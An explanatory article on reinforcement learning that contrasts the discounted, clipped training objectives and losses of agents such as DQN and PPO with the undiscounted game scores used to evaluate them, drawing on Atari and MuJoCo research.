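# Training losses, the discount factor and the true score in reinforcement learning

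## What does a reinforcement learning agent train on, and what is it scored on?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program (the *agent*) acts, receives a numerical grade for what happened, and adjusts itself to get higher grades more often. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening page of an introduction to the field, describes this as a formal version of the everyday idea that rewarding an agent for a behaviour makes it more likely to repeat that behaviour. Researchers use the method to train programs that play games and control robots, and to adjust language models after their initial training.

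People usually judge a reinforcement learning agent by the total points it collects in one run of a task. Training, however, usually gives later points less weight than earlier ones, often alters the points before the agent receives them, and then adjusts the agent using an error measure computed from the result. How much these changes matter depends on their details, which are easy to see in a video game.

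### One game of Breakout

Many standard examples come from the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced software that lets a learning program play hundreds of the console's games. Professional designers wrote those games for people to enjoy, so no researcher designed the scoring to suit an algorithm.

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The player earns points for breaking bricks and loses a life for missing the ball. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) trained a neural network called DQN (Deep Q-Network) on this and six other games. DQN received only the pixels, the points, the list of possible moves and a signal that the game was over.

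The *state* is the situation at a given moment. In Breakout, it consists of the positions of the paddle and ball, the ball's direction, and the remaining bricks. A single screenshot doesn't show the ball's direction, so Mnih and colleagues gave the network the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. An *action* is one of the available moves, such as left or right. DQN chose an action on every fourth frame and repeated it on the frames between. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after each step. In Breakout, it starts out as the change in the game's points, and on most steps it is zero. A *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities of actions. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to end, which in Breakout is a game from the first ball to the loss of the last life.

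The *score* is the undiscounted total of task rewards in an episode. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) calls it the primary measure of performance on Atari, and Mnih and colleagues had already used it, averaged over multiple episodes. DQN averaged 168 on Breakout, compared with a median of 31 for an expert human player given about two hours with the game and an average of 1.2 for a policy that chose moves at random.

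Later agents have scored much higher than DQN on the same measure. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) lists scores on the maze game Amidar of 1,720 for the human reference, 1,269 for a later version of DQN, and 14,387 for the highest-scoring agent in its comparison. Because a good total in one game is a poor one in another, researchers often rescale scores so that random play counts as 0 and a professional human player as 1. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) gives the Breakout scores used for this rescaling as 1.7 points for random play and 30.5 for the human player. The rescaled scores are still based on the undiscounted total.

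### Two ways to add up the rewards

The *return* is the sum of rewards from some step onward. Write $r_t$ for the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $T$ for the last step of the episode. The undiscounted return is

$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots + r_T = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} r_{t+k}$$

Taken from the first step of an episode, with the task's own rewards, this is the score. The discounted return multiplies each reward by a power of the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 that usually goes by the Greek letter gamma:

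$$G_t^{(\gamma)} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

A reward $k$ steps ahead is therefore weighted by $\gamma^k$. The two formulas agree when $\gamma = 1$, and only the immediate reward is left when $\gamma = 0$.

With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead keeps about 37% of its weight, and a reward 1,000 steps ahead keeps about 0.004%. In an invented episode, an agent earns one point at each of 10, 100 and 1,000 steps after the start. The score is 3. The discounted return from the start is 0.904 + 0.366 + 0.00004, or about 1.27, so the last point adds almost nothing to it.

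The *effective horizon*, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of steps ahead that carry substantial weight. It equals the sum of all the weights, $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$, so an agent that earned one point at every step forever would have a discounted return of 100 at a gamma of 0.99. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but less: at 0.99, the first 100 steps hold about 63% of the total weight and the next 100 hold another 23%.

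| Discount factor | Effective horizon (steps) | Weight 10 steps ahead | Weight 100 steps ahead | Weight 1,000 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.997 | 333 | 97% | 74% | 5% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 | unlimited | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For an agent that chooses an action on every fourth frame of a game running at 60 frames a second, 100 steps come to just under seven seconds of play. Later events still affect training because the agent computes a return from every step. A point near the end of a long episode counts almost fully towards the actions just before it, but the earlier an action was taken, the less the point counts towards it.

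Discounting distant rewards can lower an agent's score. Mnih and colleagues noted that feedback about an action may arrive only after many thousands of steps. On Seaquest, a submarine game, their DQN agent averaged 1,705 points, compared with 28,010 for the human player. They attributed the gap in this and two other games to the need for strategies that extend over long time scales. They did not vary the discount factor, so their experiments cannot show how much of the gap it caused.

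In a *continuing task*, one that never ends, the undiscounted total reward may be infinite, but a gamma below 1 keeps the sum finite as long as the rewards are bounded. Discounting also favors reaching a goal sooner. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) uses the example of a navigation task that gives a single reward on arrival. The undiscounted return is the same however long the agent takes to arrive. With a discount of 0.99, a goal worth 1 point contributes 0.61 if the agent needs 50 steps and 0.37 if it needs 100.

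### How the agent learns

The agent has to work with predictions of the return because the return lies in the future. A *value function* predicts the expected return from a given state, or from a given action in that state. In modern agents, a neural network computes this prediction using many adjustable numbers called *weights*. Training changes the weights using the gradient of a quantity called the *loss*. The gradient gives the direction to move each weight to lower the loss, and training moves the weight slightly in that direction.

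DQN is an example of value learning. Its network predicts a return for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction, except for a share of random moves that let it discover alternatives. Suppose the network predicts 5.0 for moving left. The agent moves left, breaks a brick for 1 point, and reaches a state where the highest prediction is 4.5. With gamma at 0.99, the target for the earlier prediction is 1 + 0.99 × 4.5, or 5.455. The loss measures the gap between the prediction and the target, and training raises the prediction slightly to reduce it. Every target includes the discount factor, so the network learns to predict a discounted return.

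Policy gradient methods adjust the policy itself. The network outputs a probability for each action, the agent samples an action from those probabilities, and training makes the actions that did better than expected more likely and the others less likely. *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (Tang, Rowland and colleagues, 2021) defines "better than expected" using the *advantage*, which is the expected return after taking an action minus the expected return from the same state when the policy chooses the action. Many of these agents have an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that predicts returns. The critic usually predicts discounted returns, so gamma enters here as well.

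Researchers also choose settings called *hyperparameters* before training begins, unlike the weights, which training changes. A typical hyperparameter is the learning rate, which controls how far one update moves the weights. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) lists a discount factor (gamma) of 0.99 directly above the learning rate in the settings for an Atari agent. Researchers disagree about whether gamma is a hyperparameter or part of the definition of the task.

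### From the designer's wish to the weight update

Put in order, the pieces form a chain:

what the designer wants → the score → the reward as the agent receives it → the discounted return → the loss → the weight update

Something can change at every arrow.

Someone who builds a Breakout agent presumably wants it to play well, and points are a decent measure of that, though they are a worse measure in other games. Machado and colleagues warn that an agent can sometimes maximise its score by collecting small rewards in a loop, ignoring what a human player would consider the main goal. A better learning algorithm does not help, since it only makes the agent better at collecting points.

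Researchers often rescale or clip the game's score to get the reward that the agent trains on. They may also change when an episode ends. Many training set-ups end it when the agent loses a life, while evaluation continues until the game is over. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) points out that this makes the agent risk averse, because losing a life cuts off all later reward. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, shows that ending episodes on a lost life can change DQN's results a great deal. Among widely used software libraries, Dopamine and Gymnasium leave this setting off by default, while CleanRL and StableBaselines3 switch it on, so two groups can believe they are training on the same game when their episodes end at different points.

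Gamma is used to turn rewards into a discounted return. A researcher can change it from 0.99 to 0.999 without changing the game or its points, and the agent then trains towards a different sum. Castro concludes that a policy is "optimal" only relative to a discount factor. If two policies are each the best for a different gamma, neither discounted sum can be used to decide which policy is better. On Atari, researchers compare policies by their game scores.

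A falling loss also doesn't guarantee a higher score. *rl qa* (2021), a set of questions and answers on Eric Jang's blog, describes a task with an all-or-nothing reward for coming close enough to a target. An update might cut the agent's error from 0.01 to 0.005 and lower the actor's loss, yet leave the reward unchanged. Rewards can also rise while the loss stays flat. In Mnih and colleagues' training curves for Breakout and Seaquest, the network's predicted return climbed smoothly while the average reward per episode fluctuated. They reasonably took the smooth curve as a sign of stable learning, but it measures the network's own forecast of discounted reward and is little evidence of the score.

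The loss alone does not determine how the weights change. DQN estimated each gradient from 32 stored steps, and the learning rate and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) determined how much the weights changed. Castro cites earlier work in which replacing DQN's original optimiser with a newer one brought significant improvements. The weights also affect the data the agent collects next. Mnih and colleagues explain that if the network currently favours moving left, the left-hand side of the screen will dominate the next batch of experience. DQN reduced this effect by training on a random sample of stored steps.

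### What published results report

Most agents with published Atari results trained on a discounted objective, but their scores are undiscounted totals. Castro states that the discount factor, gamma, is central to most of the algorithms but plays no part in the reported performance, which is the average undiscounted reward per episode.

In 2018, *Observe and Look Further* described a discount factor of 0.99 as the usual choice and the highest value that had until then allowed stable learning on all the games. Its own method reached 0.999. Eight years later, 0.99 is still easy to find in both families of methods. Besides the value-learning agent already mentioned, *Relative Value Learning* (2026) uses it for a policy gradient agent on 49 Atari games. *Physical Atari* (2026), a platform for real-time learning on robots, applies it per frame and logs episode scores during learning.

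Some agents use both discounted and undiscounted returns. The baseline agent in *Return-based Scaling* (2021) trains on a discounted return with a gamma of 0.997. Another version of the agent has several output heads, and before each episode a selection rule picks the head most likely to achieve a high undiscounted return.

Training and scoring also differ for simulated robots. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) uses tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, in which a virtual ant, cheetah or humanoid should run as fast as possible without falling. Researchers commonly train on these tasks with discounting and always evaluate without it. Tang and colleagues report that the most common discount factor on these tasks is 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, while the evaluation runs for 1,000. They add that in most applications of reinforcement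 learning, people care about the undiscounted total.

Castro proposes reporting both the training and evaluation discounts. The *training discount* is the gamma inside the learning algorithm, and an agent may have more than one. The *evaluation discount* is the gamma implied by the performance measure, which is 1 for Atari scores. Training discounts may differ between the algorithms in a comparison, but the evaluation discount must be the same for all of them. Castro does not treat a mismatch between them as a mistake, and suggests that it may even be desirable as a kind of test setting. Machado and colleagues accepted the mismatch because Atari agents generally performed better when they maximised the discounted sum, even though the evaluation was undiscounted.

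## How do training losses differ from the score they are meant to raise?

Training differs from the score in more ways than discounting. The losses that agents minimise are poor measures of how well they play, and researchers often change the rewards and where episodes end before computing those losses. DQN and PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a widely used policy gradient method, illustrate this for the two main families of algorithms.

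### The DQN loss, term by term

Take one stored step, in which the agent was in state $s$, chose action $a$, received reward $r$ and arrived in state $s'$. DQN's loss for that step is

$$L = \Big( Q(s,a) - \big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} \bar{Q}(s',a') \,\big] \Big)^2$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the network's prediction of the discounted return. The square brackets hold the target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the action predicted to be best in the next state. The bar over the second $Q$ marks an older copy of the same network. The algorithm refreshes this copy only occasionally, so that the target doesn't move with every update. In the earlier Breakout example, the prediction was 5.0 and the target 5.455, so the gap is 0.455 and the loss is about 0.207. As van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, DQN also clipped the gap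 to between −1 and 1. This keeps one surprising step from moving the weights too far.

The score doesn't appear in this formula. The loss measures how consistent the network's predictions are with each other and with the latest reward, so an agent can have a low loss while playing terribly. An agent that never breaks a brick and predicts a return of zero everywhere has a loss of zero, because every target is also zero.

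Once that agent starts to break bricks, its rewards exceed its predictions and the loss jumps, even though the agent has improved. Higher scores can also keep the loss high later. If returns grow tenfold and the predictions stay 10% off, the gaps grow tenfold and the squared gaps a hundredfold. Refreshing the older copy changes all the targets at once, which can cause another jump. A DQN's loss can therefore rise during a successful run.

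### Small one-step errors can hide large value errors

The *Bellman error* is the expected gap between a prediction and its one-step target. The *value error* is the gap between the prediction and the true expected return. Researchers can compute the Bellman error from stored steps, but they usually can't measure the value error. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) showed in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that the Bellman error can be a very poor substitute for the value error.

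They studied the simpler problem of predicting returns for a fixed policy. Write $\Delta$ for the value error. The true values satisfy the one-step equation exactly, so they cancel, and only the errors remain:

$$\text{Bellman error} = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s',a')\big]$$

If a value function's predictions are all 100 too high and gamma is 0.99, its Bellman error is 100 − 0.99 × 100 = 1. A second value function, whose predictions are each 1 too high or 1 too low at random, also has an expected absolute Bellman error of 1, although its predictions are a hundred times more accurate.

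Fujimoto and colleagues proved that when the average absolute Bellman error is 1 and gamma is 0.99, the average value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. The upper limit is the Bellman error times the effective horizon, so at a gamma of 0.999 it would be 1,000. The Bellman error therefore becomes a weaker check on the value error as the training horizon gets longer.

Even the value error is an imperfect guide to the score. DQN takes the action with the highest predicted value. Adding 100 to every prediction leaves their order unchanged, so it would not by itself make the agent play badly. Much smaller errors can do more harm if they make the wrong action's prediction the highest.

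Gaps in the data make the problem worse. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states and no rewards, so every true value is zero. The dataset contains only the step from the first state to the second. A network can assign the first state any value $C$ and the second state $C/\gamma$ and still have zero Bellman error on the data, because the dataset has no step from the second state that would correct its value.

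To see whether this happens in practice, they trained value functions to predict the returns of expert policies on simulated MuJoCo robots. *Bellman residual minimisation* closes the gap between the prediction and the target by changing both. *Fitted Q-evaluation* changes only the prediction and holds the target fixed for a time, as DQN does. The table gives results for data from a slightly noisy version of the expert policy and shows the value error as a share of the average true value.

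| Task | Method | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Bellman residual minimisation | 2.02 | 36% |
| HalfCheetah | Fitted Q-evaluation | 1,375.71 | 13% |
| Ant | Bellman residual minimisation | 5.36 | 81% |
| Ant | Fitted Q-evaluation | 838.39 | 11% |
| Humanoid | Bellman residual minimisation | 0.53 | 69% |
| Humanoid | Fitted Q-evaluation | 137.83 | 3% |

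On all three tasks, the method with the much lower Bellman error made less accurate predictions. Fitted Q-evaluation's own loss was no better a measure of accuracy, which Fujimoto and colleagues attribute to its target changing during training.

The Bellman error can still be useful. Within a single algorithm, on data from the policy being evaluated, the two errors correlated strongly. A researcher could reasonably use the Bellman error as a training objective in that setting, but not to rank value functions from different algorithms. The experiments measured only the accuracy of predictions, not what happens to the score when an agent acts on those predictions and its policy changes as a result.

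### The PPO surrogate, term by term

PPO changes the policy directly. It is still widely used, and *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) calls it a default baseline for training large language models. PPO collects a batch of steps with the current policy, then updates the network several times on that batch to maximise a *surrogate objective*, a formula that stands in for the return. The loss is the surrogate with its sign reversed, usually plus a second loss for the critic.

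The surrogate starts from a ratio of probabilities:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the policy now gives to the action the agent took, and the denominator is the probability it gave when the agent collected the batch. If an update raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.24, the ratio is 1.2. The surrogate multiplies this ratio by $\hat{A}_t$, the estimated advantage of the action, and limits the benefit of moving too far:

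$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. With the common value $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose an action has a probability of 0.20 and an advantage of +2. Raising its probability to 0.24 increases its term from 2 to 2.4, but raising it further leaves the term at 2.4, so the term's gradient becomes zero. If the advantage is −2 instead, the gradient becomes zero once the probability falls below 0.16.

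The minimum matters when an update has moved a probability in the wrong direction. If the bad action's probability has risen to 0.30, its ratio is 1.5, the clipped term is −2.4 and the unclipped term is −3. The minimum selects the unclipped term, whose gradient lowers the action's probability again. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) describes the resulting objective as a pessimistic bound on the unclipped surrogate.

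The surrogate's value doesn't measure the agent's score. Implementations often rescale the advantages so that they average zero over the batch. Every ratio is 1 at the start of each round, so the surrogate equals that average and starts at zero, whether the agent is scoring 10 points a game or 10,000.

The surrogate also ignores that a changed policy visits different states. PPO evaluates the new policy on states that the old one visited, while the exact formula for the improvement would reweight each state by how much more or less often the new policy reaches it. Separately, the exact formula would include a power of gamma that the usual update omits. Using the old policy's states is a good approximation while the two policies are close, but it gets worse as they separate. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) therefore describes each round as an ordinary policy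 gradient step followed by steps that become less and less reliable.

In *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, Siboni (2026) measured the effect of leaving out the state weights. He used a toy task, sequences of six choices from four options, so that he could compute the exact gradient. With the largest policy change he tested, the cosine between the gradient of PPO's surrogate without clipping and the exact gradient was 0.20, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. The error comes from the formula, so more data would not fix it. However, the policy change was large, and clipping exists partly to discourage changes of that size. The paper is a single-author preprint from a company. In its training experiments, a correction that stayed on throughout either made no difference or did harm, because it made the estimates much noisier.

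### Does raising the surrogate raise the reward?

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) compared the surrogate with the reward that policies earned. They trained agents on MuJoCo tasks with PPO and its predecessor, TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization), which explicitly limits how far each update can change the policy. At several points in training, they moved the network's weights in the direction of the next update and computed both the surrogate and the reward for the resulting policies.

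Early in training, the surrogate and the reward rose together. Later, on the Humanoid task, updates that increased the surrogate often lowered the reward. These results used the usual batch size of about 2,000 environment steps, so noisy estimates could have caused the mismatch. Ilyas and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with several orders of magnitude more data. TRPO's surrogate then matched the reward much more closely, but PPO's update direction still consistently led to lower reward.

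That difference suggests a problem with PPO's surrogate itself, although the two set-ups also differed in other ways. For example, only PPO trained on normalised and clipped rewards.

Ilyas and colleagues found similar discrepancies elsewhere in the algorithms. The critic fitted its training targets well, but on Walker2d its predictions were about 50% off the true values. Even so, agents trained with a critic earned almost ten times as much reward as agents trained without one. The gradient estimates correlated poorly with a reference gradient computed from ten million steps, and the correlation was sometimes zero or negative. The agents still kept improving, so training can evidently succeed even when individual updates are unreliable. The researchers said they couldn't explain why.

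In *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Schneider, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) varied the weights of PPO agents along two random directions after a million training steps. They evaluated the loss and the discounted reward at each point on a 31-by-31 grid, with 200,000 samples per point. The two surfaces had strikingly different shapes, which they took as support for Ilyas and colleagues. The support is only partial, because they compared the plots by eye and training doesn't follow random directions. They also measured discounted reward, so their comparison doesn't show how the loss relates to the true score. In the same experiments, the better-performing versions of one task had less accurate gradient estimates than the worst-performing version.

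A drop in reward after an update could also come from a step that is too long. *Cliff Diving* (2022) plotted reward along policy gradient directions and found "cliffs" in some games, including Pong, where the reward rose briefly and then fell sharply. A long step in such a direction can lower the reward even if the gradient points the right way at the start. The 2018 results are consistent with both explanations. They come from a few simulated robots, so we can't tell from them how often PPO's updates lower the reward on other tasks.

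### Clipped rewards

An inaccurate critic or a noisy surrogate can still lead to good behaviour if the errors shrink. But if researchers change the rewards, an agent that learned them perfectly might still play the game badly. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists reward clipping and discounting as the two popular ways researchers train agents on something other than what they evaluate.

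DQN clips every reward to between −1 and 1. Atari games award very different numbers of points, and larger rewards produce larger updates, so a learning rate that suits one game could be far too high for another. Clipping lets one set of hyperparameters work for all of them. In most games it turns every gain into 1 and every loss into −1, so the agent learns to collect rewards often, regardless of their size.

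Ms. Pac-Man shows the cost. The player eats pellets in a maze and, for a short time after eating a special one, can eat the ghosts as well. In an invented stretch of play, let a pellet be worth 10 points and four ghosts in a row 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. The agent has time for one of two plans:

| Plan | Points in the game | Total after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Eat 50 pellets | 500 | 50 |
| Eat 10 pellets and four ghosts | 3,100 | 14 |

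The ghost plan earns more than six times as many points as the pellet plan, but with clipping, the pellet plan's total is more than three times the ghost plan's. An agent that perfectly maximised the clipped total would therefore choose the lower-scoring plan, even without discounting.

Van Hasselt and colleagues found that simply switching off clipping made the size of the updates hard to control. Across 57 games, the typical gradient size varied by more than six orders of magnitude, compared with almost four with clipping. Their alternative, Pop-Art, keeps the real rewards and rescales the learning targets using a running average and spread. Whenever that scale changes, the algorithm also adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in points stay the same. With Pop-Art, gradient size varied by less than two orders of magnitude, and a ghost worth 1,600 points still added that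 full amount to the return.

In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent with clipped rewards showed no preference for ghosts over pellets, while the Pop-Art agent hunted ghosts and scored higher. Pop-Art also scored much higher than clipping on Centipede and Gopher, but much lower on Video Pinball and Star Gunner. It did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference in human-normalised score was only 0.4%, while the mean was 34%, so a few large gains account for much of the mean.

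Time Pilot, a flying game, is a counterexample. The Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earned many points and took it to the next level. The agent with clipped rewards ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that this was partly because a discount factor of 0.99 made both agents short-sighted. They did not test other values, but the explanation is plausible. If so, clipping happened to offset some of the harm from discounting, and removing only the clipping lowered the score.

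Later results were mixed too. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained a single agent on all 57 games at once. With Pop-Art, the agent's median score was 110% of the human level with clipping and 101% without. The baseline without Pop-Art barely reached 60% with clipping and stayed close to 0% without clipping. In *Return-based Scaling*, clipping gave a significantly higher mean score than the other ways of handling reward size. The paper's explanation is that many Atari games are designed so that collecting many rewards of any size is a good way to play.

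By 2021, designers of agents that learned from unclipped rewards had mostly switched to having them learn a compressed version of the predicted return, which reduces large values more than small ones. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this method in Agent57 and other large agents. Larger rewards still produce larger targets, so the agent can distinguish the reward for a ghost from the reward for a pellet.

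### Where an episode ends

When an episode ends, the DQN target is the last reward alone, because there is no next state to predict from. If the episode ends too early, the network learns to predict no future reward even though there are still points to collect.

Ending training episodes when the agent loses a life deliberately makes the training objective differ from the score. It gives the agent a clear signal that something went wrong, which Breakout's points don't provide, but it also exaggerates how much losing a life matters. Suppose that, in discounted points, the future is worth 4.5 if the agent keeps its current life and 4.0 if it loses that life and plays on with the next. A shot that gains 1 extra point at a 30% risk of losing the life is worth taking, because the expected loss is only 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15. If the episode ends when the life is lost, the agent is trained as if the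 future after that were worth 0. If the current life alone is worth 3.5, the expected loss becomes 0.3 × 3.5, or 1.05, which is more than the point gained, so the agent learns to avoid the shot.

Castro used the Dopamine library to train DQN with and without ending episodes when a life is lost, running each version five times, and found that this setting can greatly change the results. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* avoided the issue in its experiments by ignoring the emulator's count of lives.

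Time limits can cause the same error by accident. Training code often stops a simulated robot after 1,000 steps even though the robot could have kept running. Suppose it earns 1 point per step. With a gamma of 0.99, the discounted return of running indefinitely is 100. If the code records the time limit as a real ending, the target at the last step is 1, while the return from step 500 is still above 99. The robot may be in exactly the same position at both steps, and unless its observations include a clock, the network has to give both states the same prediction. The usual fix is to stop the run but still add the discounted prediction for the next state to the target.

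Whether that remedy is right depends on the score. If people count only the points from the first 1,000 steps, the limit is part of the task, and giving the agent the remaining time as an input fits the task better. Evaluation limits also vary. Van Hasselt and colleagues let their agents play for up to 30 minutes per game, whereas the DQN evaluation they followed allowed five. An agent that survives past five minutes can collect more points under the longer limit without having learned anything new.

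### Other Atari settings

Castro also varied settings that look like technical details. DQN's performance across a set of five games depended heavily on *frame skip*, the number of frames for which the game repeats each action, and on the number of recent frames the network receives. It also depended heavily on whether the agent had all 18 joystick actions or a reduced set without the redundant ones, which in the game Phoenix leaves 8. The ranking of DQN and Rainbow, a later agent that builds on it, could change dramatically depending on which subset of games was averaged.

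Frame skip also changes how much game time a discount factor covers, because the algorithm applies gamma once per action. If each action lasts one frame instead of four, the 100-step horizon at a gamma of 0.99 shrinks from almost seven seconds of play to less than two. Two researchers can therefore report the same discount but have trained agents with very different horizons in game time.

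## Does the discount factor belong to the problem or to the agent?

Some researchers include gamma in the definition of the task, and others treat it as a setting of the learning algorithm. Changing the frame skip changes how much game time a given gamma covers, even though the game and its points stay the same. This is easier to explain if gamma is a setting of DQN than if it is a fact about Breakout. A more recent line of work derives gamma from the designer's preferences and lets it change from one step to the next.

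### Gamma as part of the task

The standard model of a task in reinforcement learning is the *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of reaching each next state after each action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) notes that the usual definition also includes a discount factor, gamma. Under that definition, Breakout with a gamma of 0.99 is a different task from Breakout with a gamma of 0.999.

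The best argument that the discount factor, gamma, belongs to the problem is that it can represent a real feature of the task. If the rewards are sums of money and the interest rate is 5% a year, a dollar received in a year is worth about 95 cents today, so a task with yearly steps has a gamma of about 0.952. Gamma may also reflect a designer's preference for earlier results.

An interest rate determines a gamma only once the length of a step is fixed. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, compares this to annual interest rates being larger than monthly ones. With monthly steps, a rate of 5% a year gives a gamma of about 0.996. Small mistakes in gamma also matter, since raising it from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant stream of rewards by more than 10%.

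Gamma can also stand for the risk that the task ends early. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of breaking down at every step. Its chance of surviving 100 steps is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so a reward 100 steps ahead is worth 37% of its full value on average. A gamma of 0.99 gives that reward the same weight. Fedus and colleagues state that, for every policy, discounting by gamma gives the same expected value as adding up undiscounted rewards when the agent has a $1-\gamma$ chance of dying at each step.

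The risk of an episode ending early justifies discounting only if the simulator leaves that risk out. A Breakout game already ends when the player loses the last life, and the score reflects that. Adding a gamma of 0.99 is like adding a further 1% chance that the game ends at every action.

### When the risk is unknown

The survival argument leads to a constant gamma only if the agent knows the risk. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of dying at each step in half of all environments and a 1% chance in the other half, and it can't tell which kind it is in. Its chance of surviving the first step is 94.5%. If it is still alive after 50 steps, it is almost certainly in one of the safer environments, and its chance of surviving the next step is about 98.9%. One more step of delay therefore reduces the value of a distant reward by a smaller fraction than that of a near one, which no constant gamma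 can reproduce.

Fedus and colleagues use a 1998 result by Sozou to turn this into a formula. The *hazard rate*, $\lambda$, measures the risk of dying per unit of time. If the agent knows $\lambda$, its chance of surviving to time $t$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$, which equals $\gamma^t$ with $\gamma = e^{-\lambda}$. If it knows only that $\lambda$ comes from an exponential distribution with mean $k$, it has to average over the possible rates:

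$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{k}\, e^{-\lambda/k}\, e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{1}{1+kt}$$

Uncertainty about the hazard rate can produce *hyperbolic discounting*. A reward 100 steps ahead keeps 0.7% of its weight if the hazard rate is known to be 0.05, but 17% if the rate is unknown and averages 0.05.

Experiments have found roughly this pattern in people, monkeys, rats and pigeons. Fedus and colleagues give the example of a stranger who offers $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million now, but if the choice were between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366 days, many would wait the extra day. A constant gamma can't produce both choices, because the extra day multiplies the value by the same factor in each case.

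The two choices make sense if the person doesn't know how reliable the stranger is, though they can look irrational. A promise that has held for 365 days will probably hold for one more. Someone who updates their estimate of the risk in this way will still want to wait when day 365 arrives, whereas someone who restarts the same hyperbolic curve each day will change their mind and take the million.

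Fedus and colleagues tested the idea in a small environment called Pathworld. The agent chooses one of several paths, where path $i$ takes $i^2$ steps and gives a reward of $i$. They trained the agent with hyperbolic discounting and no risk of death, then evaluated it on undiscounted reward with a hidden hazard rate that changed from episode to episode. When the agent's assumed distribution of hazards was correct, its value predictions were almost exact, with a mean squared error of 0.002. With a constant gamma of 0.975, the agent chose the right path but predicted values much less accurately.

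The advantage of hyperbolic discounting shrank when the hazards came from a uniform distribution that the agent did not expect. The error was 0.235 for hyperbolic discounting, 0.266 for a constant gamma of 0.975, and 4.029 for a constant gamma of 0.99. Hyperbolic discounting was therefore only slightly better than a well-chosen constant, though choosing that constant requires some knowledge of the risk.

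In Fedus and colleagues' Atari experiments, an agent that acted on hyperbolic values beat the Rainbow agent it was built on in 14 of 19 games. A second version learned values for the same set of horizons but acted on ordinary discounted values, and it did about equally well, so the gain apparently came from learning several horizons at once. This fits their account that hyperbolic discounting helps only if the hazard is unknown and the agent must choose between small rewards nearby and larger ones further away.

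### Gamma as a setting of the algorithm

Schwartz (1993) argued in *A Reinforcement Learning Method for Maximizing Undiscounted Rewards* that researchers discounted out of neither desire nor necessity. Schwartz proposed R-learning, which resembles the value learning in DQN but maximises an undiscounted measure of performance. In some simple early experiments, it did much better than the discounted method.

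*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) also starts from an undiscounted task, where the aim is to maximise the expected total reward. The algorithm uses gamma only when estimating how good an action was. Gamma reduces the noise in that estimate but biases it.

Suppose an action adds 1 point five steps later, while each of the next 1,000 rewards varies at random with a standard deviation of 1. The undiscounted sum of those rewards has a standard deviation of about 32, which almost hides the action's effect. With a gamma of 0.99, the standard deviation falls to about 7 while the effect falls only to 0.95, so the agent can learn from far fewer attempts. If the extra point arrives 500 steps later instead, discounting shrinks it to less than 0.01, and the agent has almost no chance of learning that the action was good.

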